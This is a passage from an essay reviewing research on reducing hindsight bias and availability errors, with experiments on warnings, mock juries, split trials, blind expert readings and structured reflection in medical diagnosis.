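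However, a remedy that works does not necessarily show what caused the bias. MacCoun (1998) describes experiments in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment rated a study more highly if its result agreed with their view. Charles Lord and his colleagues eliminated this effect by asking people how they would have rated the study if it had found the opposite. Asking them to try to be unbiased did not work. Lord concluded that the bias came from how people think, not from what they want to be true. MacCoun questions this because a thinking exercise might also counteract a motive.

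### Matching remedies to causes

In 1991 the psychologist Hal Arkes tried to link the causes of errors more closely to their remedies. According to MacCoun's summary, he divided errors into three types. People make strategy-based errors when they use a poor method, either because they know no better or to save effort. Association-based errors are side effects of memory's useful tendency to bring related ideas to mind. Psychophysical errors arise because people's sense of a quantity does not rise in proportion to the quantity itself. For example, saving 10 dollars feels like more on a 20-dollar book than on a 1,000-dollar computer.

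Arkes argued that each type of error needs its own remedy. Paying people for accuracy should reduce strategy-based errors, because people who are saving effort will work harder for money. It should do little to reduce association-based errors, because people do not choose what comes to mind. The remedy for those errors is to prompt people to think of something else.

Unlike Fischhoff's scheme, this one makes a testable prediction. MacCoun suggests that hindsight bias is an association-based error and that availability "perhaps" is too, so payment should not reduce either. Consistent with this, Tversky and Kahneman's paid subjects did no better than unpaid ones on the letter and path problems.

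Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) similarly conclude in *A User's Guide to Debiasing* that financial incentives are much less effective against biases that do not come from a lack of effort, and that they can do harm. In an experiment they cite, people who could earn money for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on a reliable formula with their own knowledge, and they did worse than people who had no money at stake.

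But it is hard to decide which type a bias belongs to. Availability produces association-based errors if examples simply spring to mind. If people use those examples as a quick substitute for counting, they are following a strategy, and a larger prize might reduce the errors. Hindsight bias is also hard to classify. It seems automatic, but the experiment with eight-digit numbers suggests that it takes some effort. Under the RAFT model, it comes from applying a sensible rule of thumb to altered knowledge. Researchers can use these types to predict which remedy will work only if they classify the bias before seeing the results.

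Ruscio (1998), in *Applying What We Have Learned*, defended the attempt to match remedies to the causes of biases. He argued that researchers should stop debating whether biases exist and instead measure how common and large they are, catalogue them by source, and apply corrective procedures.

Diagnosing a bias can help reduce it when the diagnosis is specific. *Procedural debiasing* (1987) analyses how people combine evidence as a four-stage procedure, which starts with a quick scan of the information and a choice of what to deal with first. In one experiment, training corrected a common mistake in how people adjusted their estimates as they combined evidence. In another, a focusing technique helped them weigh samples better. Both remedies came from analysing where the procedure went wrong. Models of hindsight bias could be used in the same way. Based on RAFT, for instance, one remedy might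 be to help people recover what they used to know.

### A reviewer who wants to be fair

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what they called mental contamination, in which unconscious or uncontrollable mental processes lead a person to a judgment, emotion or action they do not want. Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, list the conditions that Wilson and Brekke set for removing it. The person must be aware of the unwanted process, want to correct it, know the direction and size of the error, and have enough control and mental resources to adjust their response.

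Suppose a bank lends money to a restaurant that then goes bankrupt, and the bank asks a senior colleague of the loan officer's to review the decision. The bank's rule is to refuse any applicant with more than a 15 percent chance of default. The reviewer has the same file the loan officer had and must estimate how likely default looked at the time. She wants to be fair, and she puts the chance at 18 percent.

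The reviewer already has the motivation, but it cannot help until she realises that the outcome has influenced her. This is easy to miss because, to her, it just feels like reading the file carefully. She reads in the file that a rival restaurant was about to open across the street, and this now looks like an obvious warning. Fischhoff's students also thought facts were more relevant when they fitted the outcome they had read about.

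Suppose she has heard of hindsight bias and suspects it. She can be fairly confident that her estimate is too high, because people who know about a default usually think it was more likely than they otherwise would have, though they sometimes underestimate how predictable a very surprising outcome was. The size of the error is much harder to judge, because she cannot reread the file without knowing about the default. She remembers that reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it in Fischhoff's first experiment, so she halves her own odds, which lowers her estimate from 18 percent to 10.

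The table shows what this correction does in three situations, all of which look the same to her.

| Effect of knowing the outcome on her odds | Estimate without knowing the outcome | Estimate knowing the outcome | Estimate after halving the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Doubled | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Roughly quadrupled | 5% | 18% | 10% |

Her correction is right only if learning the outcome doubled her odds. If it quadrupled them, her estimate is still too high, although she correctly clears the loan officer. If it had no effect, she has overcorrected and clears an officer who broke the bank's rule. She cannot tell from the research which situation she is in, because the size of the shift varied widely across Fischhoff's passages.

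She may also lack enough control over her judgement to correct it. She can easily lower a number, but knowing the outcome has changed how she interprets the whole file, so her report may still criticise the officer for missing the warning about the rival restaurant. Going back over each piece of evidence would take time and concentration that a busy reviewer may not have.

### Correcting too much

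Wilson and Brekke found that awareness of an influence removed its effect in some experiments, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes their summary in a post for Econlib (2010).

One of their main examples is priming, in which recently used ideas affect later judgments. People who have been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. If they realise that kindness is on their mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) found this kind of reversal when they reminded people of the earlier task before asking for the judgment. But priming experiments have replicated poorly, so these studies are weak evidence about how often people overcorrect.

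Caplan says economists would be more inclined to treat a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence that people are rational, presumably because they think the errors cancel out. But if people consistently correct too little in one study and too much in another, both groups are biased. A loan officer whose reviewer undercorrects is still misjudged, even if other reviewers overcorrect by the same amount.

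Availability errors are also difficult to correct because they can go in either direction. People first have to work out whether the thing they are judging comes to mind too easily or not easily enough. But they can often look up the true number instead. The reviewer can't look up what she would have thought before the default unless she wrote it down.

### Seeing bias in other people

People often fail to notice their own biases because of the bias blind spot, a tendency to think that one is less biased than others. Any one person who thinks so may be right, but most people cannot be less biased than the typical person.

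Kenyon and Beaulac think the bias blind spot may be the most important reason that teaching people about biases does so little to reduce them. A reviewer can accept that hindsight bias affects most people without believing it affects her. She can even accept that she is prone to it and still think the danger in this case really was obvious. A lecture on hindsight bias would not change her view of the case, because that view seems to rest on the file in front of her.

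Introspection is a poor way for people to find their own biases. They have no direct access to many of the processes that produce their judgments, so when they examine their thinking they will find only their reasons, which will seem sound. Kenyon and Beaulac cite the psychologist Cynthia Frantz's argument that just asking "Am I being fair?" lets a bias affect their judgment again. People may then hold the same view more firmly because they believe they have checked it.

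The bias blind spot may also make training less effective. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) describes an experiment on the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances. Training reduced this error least in people with a strong blind spot. The paper also cites evidence that people who think they are less biased than others are not necessarily right.

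Kenyon and Beaulac argue that facts about biases are easy to teach but do not help much. Thinking through how events could have turned out differently helps more, but in experiments a researcher usually prompts and guides people. On their own, people may not remember to do it, or may be unable to think of plausible alternatives. Kenyon and Beaulac therefore want critical thinking courses to teach people not only to watch their own thinking but also to build procedures and institutions that limit the effects of bias. For example, before disciplining anyone, the bank could require a second opinion from someone who has not heard about the default.

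### Changing the person or changing the setting

Soll and colleagues divide debiasing into remedies that modify the person and remedies that modify the environment. Education, thinking strategies and formulas that replace intuitive judgment modify the person, while incentives, reminders and default options modify the environment. Some changes to the environment encourage better thinking, and others help people reach a good result without it. For example, an employer who wants staff to save more could show them graphs of how savings grow, or offer a plan that takes larger contributions only out of future pay rises.

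They trace many biases to narrow thinking, in which people judge from what comes to mind and do not ask what is missing. In one study they describe, business students listed their objectives in choosing a summer internship and then saw a master list of objectives that other people had suggested. On average, the students ticked 15 as relevant but had thought of only about half of these themselves.

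This is close to availability, as is Soll and colleagues' example of someone asked by a relative to invest in an online business. The person thinks of famous companies that started in a garage, but not of the failures, because they never heard about them. A remedy aimed at the person would teach them to start from the failure rate of new businesses, while a change to the environment could be to print that rate on the offer.

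Another suggestion is to use hindsight to reduce overconfidence. In prospective hindsight, people imagine that a project has already failed and then explain why, which tends to bring up causes they had not considered. Soll and colleagues think this should temper excessive optimism, but they say it needs more research. If a vivid story makes an event seem more likely, as Tversky and Kahneman thought, imagining a failure in detail may make people too pessimistic.

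Fasolo and colleagues define debiasing more narrowly in their review, as methods that require people to engage their own thinking, through training, warnings or feedback. Choice architecture requires no extra effort from them, because someone else has identified the less biased option and made it easier to choose. They found 100 experiments in 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022. Of these experiments, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined the two. None directly compared debiasing with choice architecture.

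Comparing separate experiments is a poor way to judge the remedies, because differences in results could reflect the setting or the number of participants instead. The debiasing studies averaged 232 participants, and about 72 percent took place in laboratories. Choice architecture studies averaged 2,254 participants, and more than a third were field experiments. Only two of the 100 studies concerned decisions made by groups, although groups make many of the decisions in organisations.

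Fasolo and colleagues therefore present their advice on which approach to use as propositions for others to test. They expect debiasing to suit complex or unfamiliar decisions in which nobody yet knows the best answer, and organisations where staff stay long enough to use their training. They expect choice architecture to suit stable, simpler decisions with a known best option, and people who have little time to think.

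These propositions seem to favour debiasing for both hindsight bias and availability, since both affect judgments that people make before anyone has found the best answer. But an obvious remedy for hindsight bias is to keep the outcome from the reviewer, which changes the setting without requiring anyone to know the right estimate. This fits Soll and colleagues' idea of modifying the environment, but not Fasolo and colleagues' definition of choice architecture, because nobody has picked out a less biased option in advance.

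The boundary between the two approaches is also unclear. Fasolo and colleagues count a warning about a bias as debiasing, but a reminder about possible regret as choice architecture. They cite the same 2003 article, on imagining how events could have gone differently, as an example of both approaches, perhaps because it contains more than one experiment. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* instead groups remedies by whether they change people's ability or motivation, how people process information, or how judgments are structured.

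Fasolo and colleagues report that both approaches work on every category of bias they examined. This result is encouraging, but it does not help anyone choose between the approaches. It may also be too optimistic because of publication bias, since the review covers only articles in journals of above-average influence.

### What the frameworks cannot yet predict

The frameworks are still useful for ruling out remedies. A manager who followed them would not pay staff to be accurate if the staff did not know a better method, and would not expect a warning alone to work. Soll and colleagues wrote their guide for readers who want to apply remedies immediately and may not need exact forecasts.

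But none of the frameworks predicts how much a remedy will reduce a bias. Wilson and Brekke's account allows for full correction, undercorrection, overcorrection and no correction, so it predicts little unless researchers measure the conditions beforehand. For example, researchers could ask reviewers how strongly they think knowing an outcome influences people's estimates. A reviewer who thinks it triples the odds people give that outcome should cut an estimate of 18 percent to about 7 percent. Researchers could then compare the corrected estimates with those of people who never learned the outcome. In similar work on other biases in the 1990s, the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found that people tend to correct according to their own theories of how they have been influenced.

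Measuring these conditions would also help explain why some kinds of training work better than others. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) lists four training procedures that Fischhoff proposed in 1982: warning people about a bias, telling them which way it pushes their judgments, giving them feedback, and adding extended coaching. The first two cover awareness and direction, but people need feedback to learn the size of their own error. Training with personal feedback should therefore work better than a warning.

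Loan reviewers rarely get feedback on their hindsight bias, because nobody knows what they would have said without knowing the outcome. Their bank could provide this feedback with an exercise in which reviewers estimate the risk of a set of old loans, learn weeks later which ones defaulted, and then try to recall their estimates. Comparing the recalled estimates with the originals would show each reviewer how far the outcomes had shifted their memory.

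This would also address people's failure to notice how much an event has changed their view, the cause that Fischhoff emphasises in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*. He regards this failure as a form of overconfidence. His account explains why such practice should help, but not how much.

A theory would also have to predict what new errors a remedy will cause. Suppose the bank reviews 100 failed loans, and knowing the outcome raised the reviewers' estimates by 8 points in 60 cases and had no effect in the other 40. If the bank tells reviewers to subtract 8 points every time, they will correct 60 estimates and make the other 40 too low. The average size of the error will fall from 4.8 points to 3.2. If a trial measured only this average, the instruction would look like a success, although it had made 40 percent of the reviews worse.

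To tell whether a remedy reduces hindsight bias or just lowers everybody's estimates, researchers need to also give it to people who have not learned the outcome. If those people's estimates fall as well, the remedy is not specific to hindsight bias.

A remedy can also do harm even when it makes a judgment more accurate. Morewedge and colleagues mention evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking, so giving them accurate figures could lead some to smoke more.

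## Can hindsight bias be reduced?

The easiest remedy for hindsight bias is to warn people about it, and it was one of the first that researchers tried. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff (1976) gave 109 paid volunteers 27 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers and the correct one circled. One question was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. The volunteers had to say how likely they would have thought an answer was if they had not seen which was correct.

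One group received only these instructions. Fischhoff told a second group that their answers were extremely important and asked them to give the task as much attention as they could. He told a third group about the bias itself and gave an example in which seeing the answer had moved people's estimates from 50 to 60 percent. He asked them to do everything they could to avoid the bias and to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed right, but not to overcorrect.

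The table compares them with 68 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment without seeing the answers.

| Group | Average probability given to the correct answer | Excess over people who had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the answer | 52.6% | |
| Saw it, basic instructions | 62.2% | 9.6 points |
| Saw it, asked to work hard | 61.8% | 9.2 points |
| Saw it, warned about the bias | 63.1% | 10.5 points |

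Neither the appeal nor the warning helped. The third group knew that the bias existed, which way it would push them and roughly how far it had pushed other people. Wilson and Brekke later set out conditions for removing an unwanted influence, and the main one this group still lacked was the ability to adjust. The volunteers apparently could not work out what they would have thought without hindsight, even when they tried.

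Other researchers had similar results. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, list failed attempts to remove the bias by urging people to try harder, making the task more relevant to them and rewarding unbiased answers. Blank, Musch and Pohl say warnings have had limited success, citing experiments by Wood (1978) and by Pohl and Hell (1996), and add that reducing the bias substantially usually takes a lot of effort. This fits Arkes's view that payment and effort do little against errors caused by how memory links ideas.

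A fuller explanation may do more than a warning. Fischhoff cites a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, who gave people invented scores indicating that they were good or bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. People went on believing the scores even after the researchers explained that they were invented, but the belief largely disappeared when the researchers also discussed why such first impressions last. This error is different from hindsight bias, so the result is only a hint that the same approach might work for hindsight bias.

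### Telling people to ignore the outcome

A study of forensic experts seems to contradict the early failures. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) tested 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders, mostly in Switzerland and Germany. Everyone read half a page about a young man who had killed his mother, then rated his risk of reoffending, as it stood when he left prison, from 0 to 100.

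One group of participants learned nothing about what happened next. A second group read that he had gone on to commit a violent offence. A third group read the same thing, but the researchers told them to ignore it because nobody could have known it at the time.

| Average risk rating | No outcome | Told that he re-offended | Told, and instructed to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 78 | 64 |
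| Professionals | 45 | 50 | 45 |

Weber and colleagues concluded that students were biased, that the instruction helped them, and that the professionals did not need it. The first two conclusions depend on what counts as hindsight bias. The middle group had not been asked to ignore the re-offence, which is a good reason to think a man was dangerous. In Fischhoff's experiments, the bias is whatever effect of the outcome remains after people have tried to ignore it. By that measure, the students' bias was about 6 points, with a margin of error from −6 (the opposite of hindsight bias) to 18. The study therefore shows that students can largely follow a clear instruction in a simple case, but it is weak evidence that the instruction corrects a bias.

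The claim about expertise is also weakly supported. After adjustment for sex, learning of the offence raised the students' ratings by 22 points and the professionals' by 5. The 17-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance. The professionals' increase has a margin of error of about 15 points, so their bias could still be substantial.

Expertise may still help. Weber and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which psychiatrists trained in standardised risk assessment were less prone to hindsight bias than other psychiatrists. They suggest that forensic experts get feedback that most people never get, because colleagues, lawyers and judges regularly challenge their assessments. But they also cite research from 2017 in which expertise made the bias worse, and a 2023 study in which specialised training did not reduce it among members of the public.

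### Imagining another outcome

In 1976, Fischhoff had no proven remedy for hindsight bias. His best advice was to respond to any new fact by asking, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?" The question is meant to remind people of the reasons for believing the alternatives.

In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff had people who had read the results of scientific studies consider how the research could have come out differently. The exercise reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. The later experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Munnich and colleagues do not test this remedy, because neither compared people who did such an exercise with people who skipped it.

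In 1988, Arkes and three colleagues tested the idea on neuropsychologists. They gave them a patient's symptoms and three possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and told some of them which was correct. Some of the neuropsychologists had to give one reason why each diagnosis might be true before saying how likely they would have thought it. According to Roese and Vohs, these people showed less hindsight bias than those who gave no reasons, though some bias remained.

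This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the participants made the kind of judgment they make at work. The task is also short, and it is fairer than asking only for reasons against the known outcome, which could lower even an unbiased person's estimate. But the case was on paper, and nothing depended on the answer. Roese and Vohs cite further successes in accounting, political analysis and legal judgment, and call the strategy consistently effective.

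Encouraging people to think of alternatives seems to be much less effective than making them write some down. Fischhoff's third group and the mock jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment had received such encouragement.

Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. Ice and debris could catch under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge when necessary, and a flood would cost $1 million. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's rule that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. By this rule, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10 percent.

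One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24 percent) voted to hire the operator. A second group heard the same witnesses as jurors in a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these jurors, 15 of 26 (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

The third group heard the trial with extra instructions. The judge reminded the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine how wasteful an operator would have looked if no flood had occurred. These additions made practically no difference, and 14 of 25 jurors (56 percent) held the city liable.

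Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the jurors had not done what the judge asked. In the successful experiments, people had to state their reasons. But with about 25 people in each group, the difference between the two sets of jurors has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the experiment could have missed a large improvement.

The 34-point gap between the committee and the ordinary jurors may not be entirely bias either. A dock inspector testified that no boat had broken loose in winter during his ten years in the job. A retired inspector remembered four or five that had, but could not say when. The jurors also knew that a barge had broken loose and blocked the river, which gave them a good reason to trust the retired inspector's memory. Hedden defends this sort of inference. By law, the jurors had to use only what the city knew, but the city could have consulted the retired inspector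 too.

A second mock-jury experiment, the railway study that Hedden discusses, had a similar result. The psychologist Matt Groebe gives its figures in The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials. Before any accident, 33 percent of participants said the railway should stop running trains on the dangerous track. After reading of a crash, 67 percent said the company had been negligent to continue. The average estimate of the chance of an accident rose from 34 to 59 percent, although the researchers had asked people to set the crash aside.

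Kamin and Rachlinski suggested, but did not test, verdict forms on which jurors must write out other ways the events might have gone. This would make the jurors' task more like the one that worked for neuropsychologists. A grant summary on Grantome describes plans for a related experiment in which mock jurors would have to give their reasons before stating a verdict.

### When more reasons make it worse

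Writing down alternatives can also backfire. A juror who tries to list as many as possible might run out after three or four and conclude that the outcome was almost unavoidable. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested this with Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas.

In their second experiment, 79 students read the passage. Some read no ending, and the others read that one side had won. Some of those who knew the winner then listed 2 ways the other side could have won, and others had to list 10. Finally, the students estimated how likely they would have thought the reported winner was to win if they had not known the outcome.

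| What the students did | Average probability of the reported winner's victory |
|---|---|
| Read no ending | 48% |
| Knew the winner, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the winner, listed 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the winner, tried to list 10 alternatives | 68% |

Knowing the winner added 10 points for students who listed nothing and 20 points for those who tried to list 10 alternatives. The second group doubted the outcome least, even though they thought of almost 9 alternatives on average, far more than any other group. They typically rated the difficulty of the task 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for students who listed 2 alternatives. Sanna and colleagues concluded that the students had taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few ways for the war to end differently.

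Their first experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result. Students who did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about an average 55 percent chance of winning. Those who had read that this side lost gave it a 45 percent chance after listing 2 ways it could have won, and a 24 percent chance after trying to list 10. However, nobody asked these students to ignore what they knew, so they may have been giving their present opinion.

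The explanation relies on ease of retrieval, which has replicated poorly in large studies, and each group had only about 20 people. A simpler explanation for part of the effect could be that some of the ideas were weak. Someone who has to produce ten ideas about an unfamiliar war will include some far-fetched ones, such as a Gurkha plot to assassinate British commanders, and these might make the alternative outcome look less likely even if the list was easy to write. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people ready-made lists of strong or weak ideas, so that they don't have to think of any themselves.

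Roese and Vohs advise people to stop at two or three alternatives. This is sensible, since a short list is quicker and long ones seem riskier. But Sanna and colleagues compared lists of 2 and 10, so we can only guess when a list becomes too long. In their second experiment, the short list lowered the average estimate by 4 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence that a short list helps comes from other studies, such as the one with neuropsychologists.

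### Recovering the earlier view

People wouldn't have to guess what they thought before an outcome if they had a record of it. Besides testing warnings, Fischhoff measured how well people remember their own answers. When he asked 40 people to recall their answers immediately after the first round of questions, learning the correct answers made little difference. On average, they remembered giving the correct answer a probability of 64.5 percent, when they had actually given it 61.9 percent.

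In the next experiment, he kept people busy with other tasks for about an hour before asking them to recall their responses. Those who had learned the correct answers recalled 53 percent of their responses exactly, compared with 66 percent among those who had not. When people who knew the answers misremembered, they raised the probability of the correct answer 72 percent of the time. The change occurred mainly for answers that ought to have surprised them. When they had originally given the correct answer less than a 50 percent chance, they recalled a figure 18 points higher on average, but when they had given it 50 percent or more, the recalled figure was practically the same.

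Fischhoff concluded that the memory bias can only affect people who have forgotten their answers. Writing down a forecast should therefore prevent it, since people can look up their original answer instead of reconstructing it. The forecast also keeps a record of the surprises that people tend to forget.

A written forecast records what someone predicted, but a person who reads that they gave an event a 30 percent chance may still feel that it had to happen or that they really knew it would. There is little evidence on whether written predictions change these feelings. The closest recent test, the survey of conference presenters, was inconclusive because the presenters chose whether to preregister.

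A forecast is also less useful to someone judging another person's decision. Suppose a loan officer wrote that an applicant had a 10 percent chance of default, and the applicant later defaults. A reviewer who reads that note cannot claim that the officer privately expected trouble, but can still think that a careful officer would have said 25 percent. To judge that fairly, the reviewer needs to see the case as it looked at the time. The officer's notes on what information had arrived, and when, would help the reviewer exclude later facts, but would not stop the reviewer from giving too much weight to the facts that turned out to matter.

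Wu and colleagues tested a remedy for this last problem in their study of blurred photographs. They tracked everyone's eyes and found that the evaluators, who knew what each photograph showed, were less biased if they looked at it in much the same way as the original viewers had. This was only a correlation, so they ran a further experiment in which they showed evaluators where the original viewers had looked, and the evaluators' hindsight bias fell.

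This probably works because someone who knows there is a person by the tree looks at the tree and finds it hard to believe that anyone could have looked elsewhere. Seeing where the other viewer looked corrects that belief directly, without requiring the evaluator to imagine being ignorant, which people do badly. A bank might do something similar with a log of which documents the loan officer opened and for how long. But a log gives much less information than a gaze, and judging a loan involves more than noticing a shape, so this would need its own trial.

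### Splitting the trial

If people cannot set an outcome aside, the alternative is to delay telling them about it. Fischhoff pointed to an experiment on anger from the mid-1970s in which an excuse for a provocation made people retaliate less if they heard it beforehand, but had little effect if they heard it afterwards. Once people have interpreted an event, information about how to interpret it may come too late.

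Courts can use the same principle by splitting a civil trial. In an ordinary trial, jurors hear about the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's injuries together, then decide whether the defendant is liable and how much to award. In a split trial, they first hear about the conduct and decide on liability. They hear about the extent of the harm only if they find the defendant liable.

Jurors seem to consider how severe an injury was when they decide whether the defendant was careless, although in principle severity has no bearing on that question. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, cites a 2001 experiment in which mock jurors took severity into account when they judged liability, and other research in which people generally held someone more responsible when the injury was worse.

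In The Jury Expert, Groebe describes two experiments on split trials, both using a written version of the drawbridge case. In the first, 41 percent of students acting as town councillors, who knew of no flood, voted for a bridge operator. Mock jurors in an ordinary trial read about the full damage to the bakery, and 95 percent held the town liable. Mock jurors in a split trial knew that the bakery owner was suing over a flood but not how bad it had been, and 54 percent held the town liable.

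Splitting the trial therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the jurors and the councillors. Groebe concluded that it had eliminated hindsight bias, because the remaining 13-point gap was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because Groebe does not give the number of participants and the sample may have been too small to detect a remaining bias.

It is also doubtful that the split trial worked by reducing hindsight bias. The three groups did not differ reliably in how likely they thought a preventable flood was. If the jurors in the ordinary trial had seen the flood as more predictable, their estimates should have been higher. They may instead have felt sorry for the owner of a ruined bakery and wanted the town to pay. Splitting a trial would still be a good idea in that case, because sympathy is no better a reason to find negligence than hindsight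 is, but it would correct a different error.

Groebe's second experiment supports this reading. All the jurors read the split trial, but some first read about a minor flood and wrote down the most likely damage to the bakery. Others first read about the disastrous floods in Nashville and wrote down the worst damage they could imagine. In the first group, 52 percent found the town liable, compared with 76 percent in the second. Jurors who do not know how bad the harm was apparently imagine it, and lawyers can influence what they imagine. Groebe advises the defence to suggest mild outcomes and the plaintiff's lawyer to suggest severe ones.

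Groebe cites two other studies, from 1990 and 2005, in which defendants won more often in split trials. One reader of the article objected that splitting gives defendants an advantage, since many juries never reach the question of damages. Groebe replied that negligence should not depend on the extent of the damage, and added that juries that find the defendant liable in a split trial award more money than juries in ordinary trials.

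Splitting a trial cannot fully hide the outcome from jurors, because they know that nobody sues over an accident that did not happen. Kamin and Rachlinski note that courts often try liability separately from damages, but had never done so to hide the fact that an accident occurred.

### Asking someone who does not know

Reviewers outside court are freer to conceal an outcome. Roese and Vohs describe a malpractice case in which a doctor saw nothing wrong on an X-ray, but a later X-ray showed an obvious tumour. A second doctor, who had seen the later image, testified that the first should have spotted the tumour in the earlier one. A fairer way to judge the first doctor is to show the earlier X-ray to radiologists who have not heard about the case.

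A radiologist who receives a single X-ray from a lawyer will look hard for a tumour, so the organisers of such a test would have to mix it with ordinary X-rays. They would also need several readers. Suppose 30 percent of competent radiologists would notice the tumour. A single fresh reader will find it about three times in ten, and the doctor who originally missed it will then look careless. If ten people read the X-ray independently, a majority will find it only about one time in twenty. The proportion of readers who find it is a better guide to negligence than one expert's opinion, because it directly measures how hard the tumour was to see.

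Unlike the other remedies, this method does not require anyone to overcome a bias, because the new readers make a foresight judgment, like the control group in Fischhoff's experiments.

Israel's military may already do something similar. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise in which trainee intelligence officers estimate the likelihood of an attack from disguised versions of the reports available before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. Many Israelis regard the failure to foresee that war as a gross blunder. The trainees also fail to foresee it, year after year, even though they have studied the war's lessons.

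Gordon heard about the exercise from former members of the intelligence corps, so it is an anecdote, not a published experiment. Trainees may also do worse than the experienced analysts of 1973 should have done. Still, the exercise suggests that the warning signs were less obvious at the time than they seem now.

Hiding the outcome from the person judging is not always possible. In patent cases, for instance, someone has to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before it existed, which requires knowing what the invention is. In other cases, the file reveals the outcome because investigators chose which documents to collect after they knew what had gone wrong.

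### Rules that limit second-guessing

When judges and juries cannot avoid knowing the outcome, the law sometimes restricts how they may use it. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally refuse to reconsider a decision that company directors made honestly and on proper information, even if it turned out badly. Another rule prevents plaintiffs from proving negligence by pointing out that the defendant made repairs after the accident. The first rule also encourages directors to take reasonable risks, and the second encourages owners to fix hazards, so neither rule shows that lawmakers were thinking of hindsight bias.

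Some legal scholars have proposed going further, by requiring stronger proof of negligence or lowering the standard of care. In the drawbridge case, a court that believed hindsight added 5 points to jurors' estimates could tell them to find against the city only if the yearly risk was above 15 percent instead of 10. This adjustment would be right on average if the 5-point estimate were correct. But a city that had ignored a real risk of 12 percent would escape liability whenever its jurors were unbiased.

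Other scholars object that civil justice also has distortions that favour defendants. Many victims never manage to bring a claim, and jurors may distrust the motives of those who do. Removing hindsight bias, which favours plaintiffs, could therefore make the system as a whole less fair. On this view, it is safer to improve the evidence that jurors see than to adjust the result in one side's favour.

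These rules and proposals rest on legal argument, and the support for blind readings is mostly common sense. Experiments with professionals have used written cases and tested less demanding remedies, such as giving a reason for each diagnosis or being told to ignore the outcome. Gordon observed in 2014 that researchers had developed most remedies in psychology laboratories with little attention to whether institutions could use them, and that the main exception was work on the courts. Even there, most of the evidence comes from students who play jurors and usually reach their verdicts alone. A hospital or bank that reviews many cases could run a more realistic trial by randomly assigning some to reviewers who know the outcome and the rest to reviewers who do not.

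## Can availability errors be reduced?

Availability errors look easier to fix than hindsight bias, because people cannot unlearn an outcome, whereas to correct an availability error they only have to think of something else as well or look up a number. Most direct tests of this come from medicine, where a case has a correct diagnosis and researchers can show participants a misleading example beforehand.

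Suppose a doctor treats someone with inflammatory bowel disease and the next day sees a patient with chronic diarrhoea who has coeliac disease. Inflammatory bowel disease comes to mind quickly and seems to fit because the two diseases share many symptoms. The doctor may then take neutral findings as support for it and overlook those that point to coeliac disease.

Hospital records suggest that recent cases sway emergency doctors, and reading about a disease can also mislead doctors. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014), 38 residents (doctors training in a specialty) read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed written cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracy averaged 0.56 on cases that looked like the disease they had read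 about and 0.70 on cases that looked like the other one.

### Going back over the case

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) ran an earlier experiment, reported in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, to test whether doctors could undo this kind of error by reflecting on the case. At a hospital in Rotterdam, 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents first judged suggested diagnoses for six cases. They then went by first impression to diagnose eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different diagnoses.

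Finally, the residents went back over those four cases using structured reflection. In this method, a doctor lists the findings that fit the first diagnosis and those that do not, does the same for other possible diagnoses, and then decides again.

The table gives the average accuracy scores, out of 4.

| Residents | First impression, no similar case earlier | First impression, similar case earlier | After reflection, similar case earlier |
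|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

As expected, the second-year residents scored lower on cases that resembled the earlier ones. They gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it (on average 1.44 times out of 4, against 0.72). Reflecting on the cases restored about three quarters of the accuracy they had lost.

The first-year residents did better on the cases that were supposed to mislead them. They may have had too little experience to rely on first impressions, but that would explain only why they did no worse on those cases. With 18 people in each group, the result may be partly due to chance. Reflection also raised their scores, although they had no availability error to correct, so it may improve diagnosis in general.

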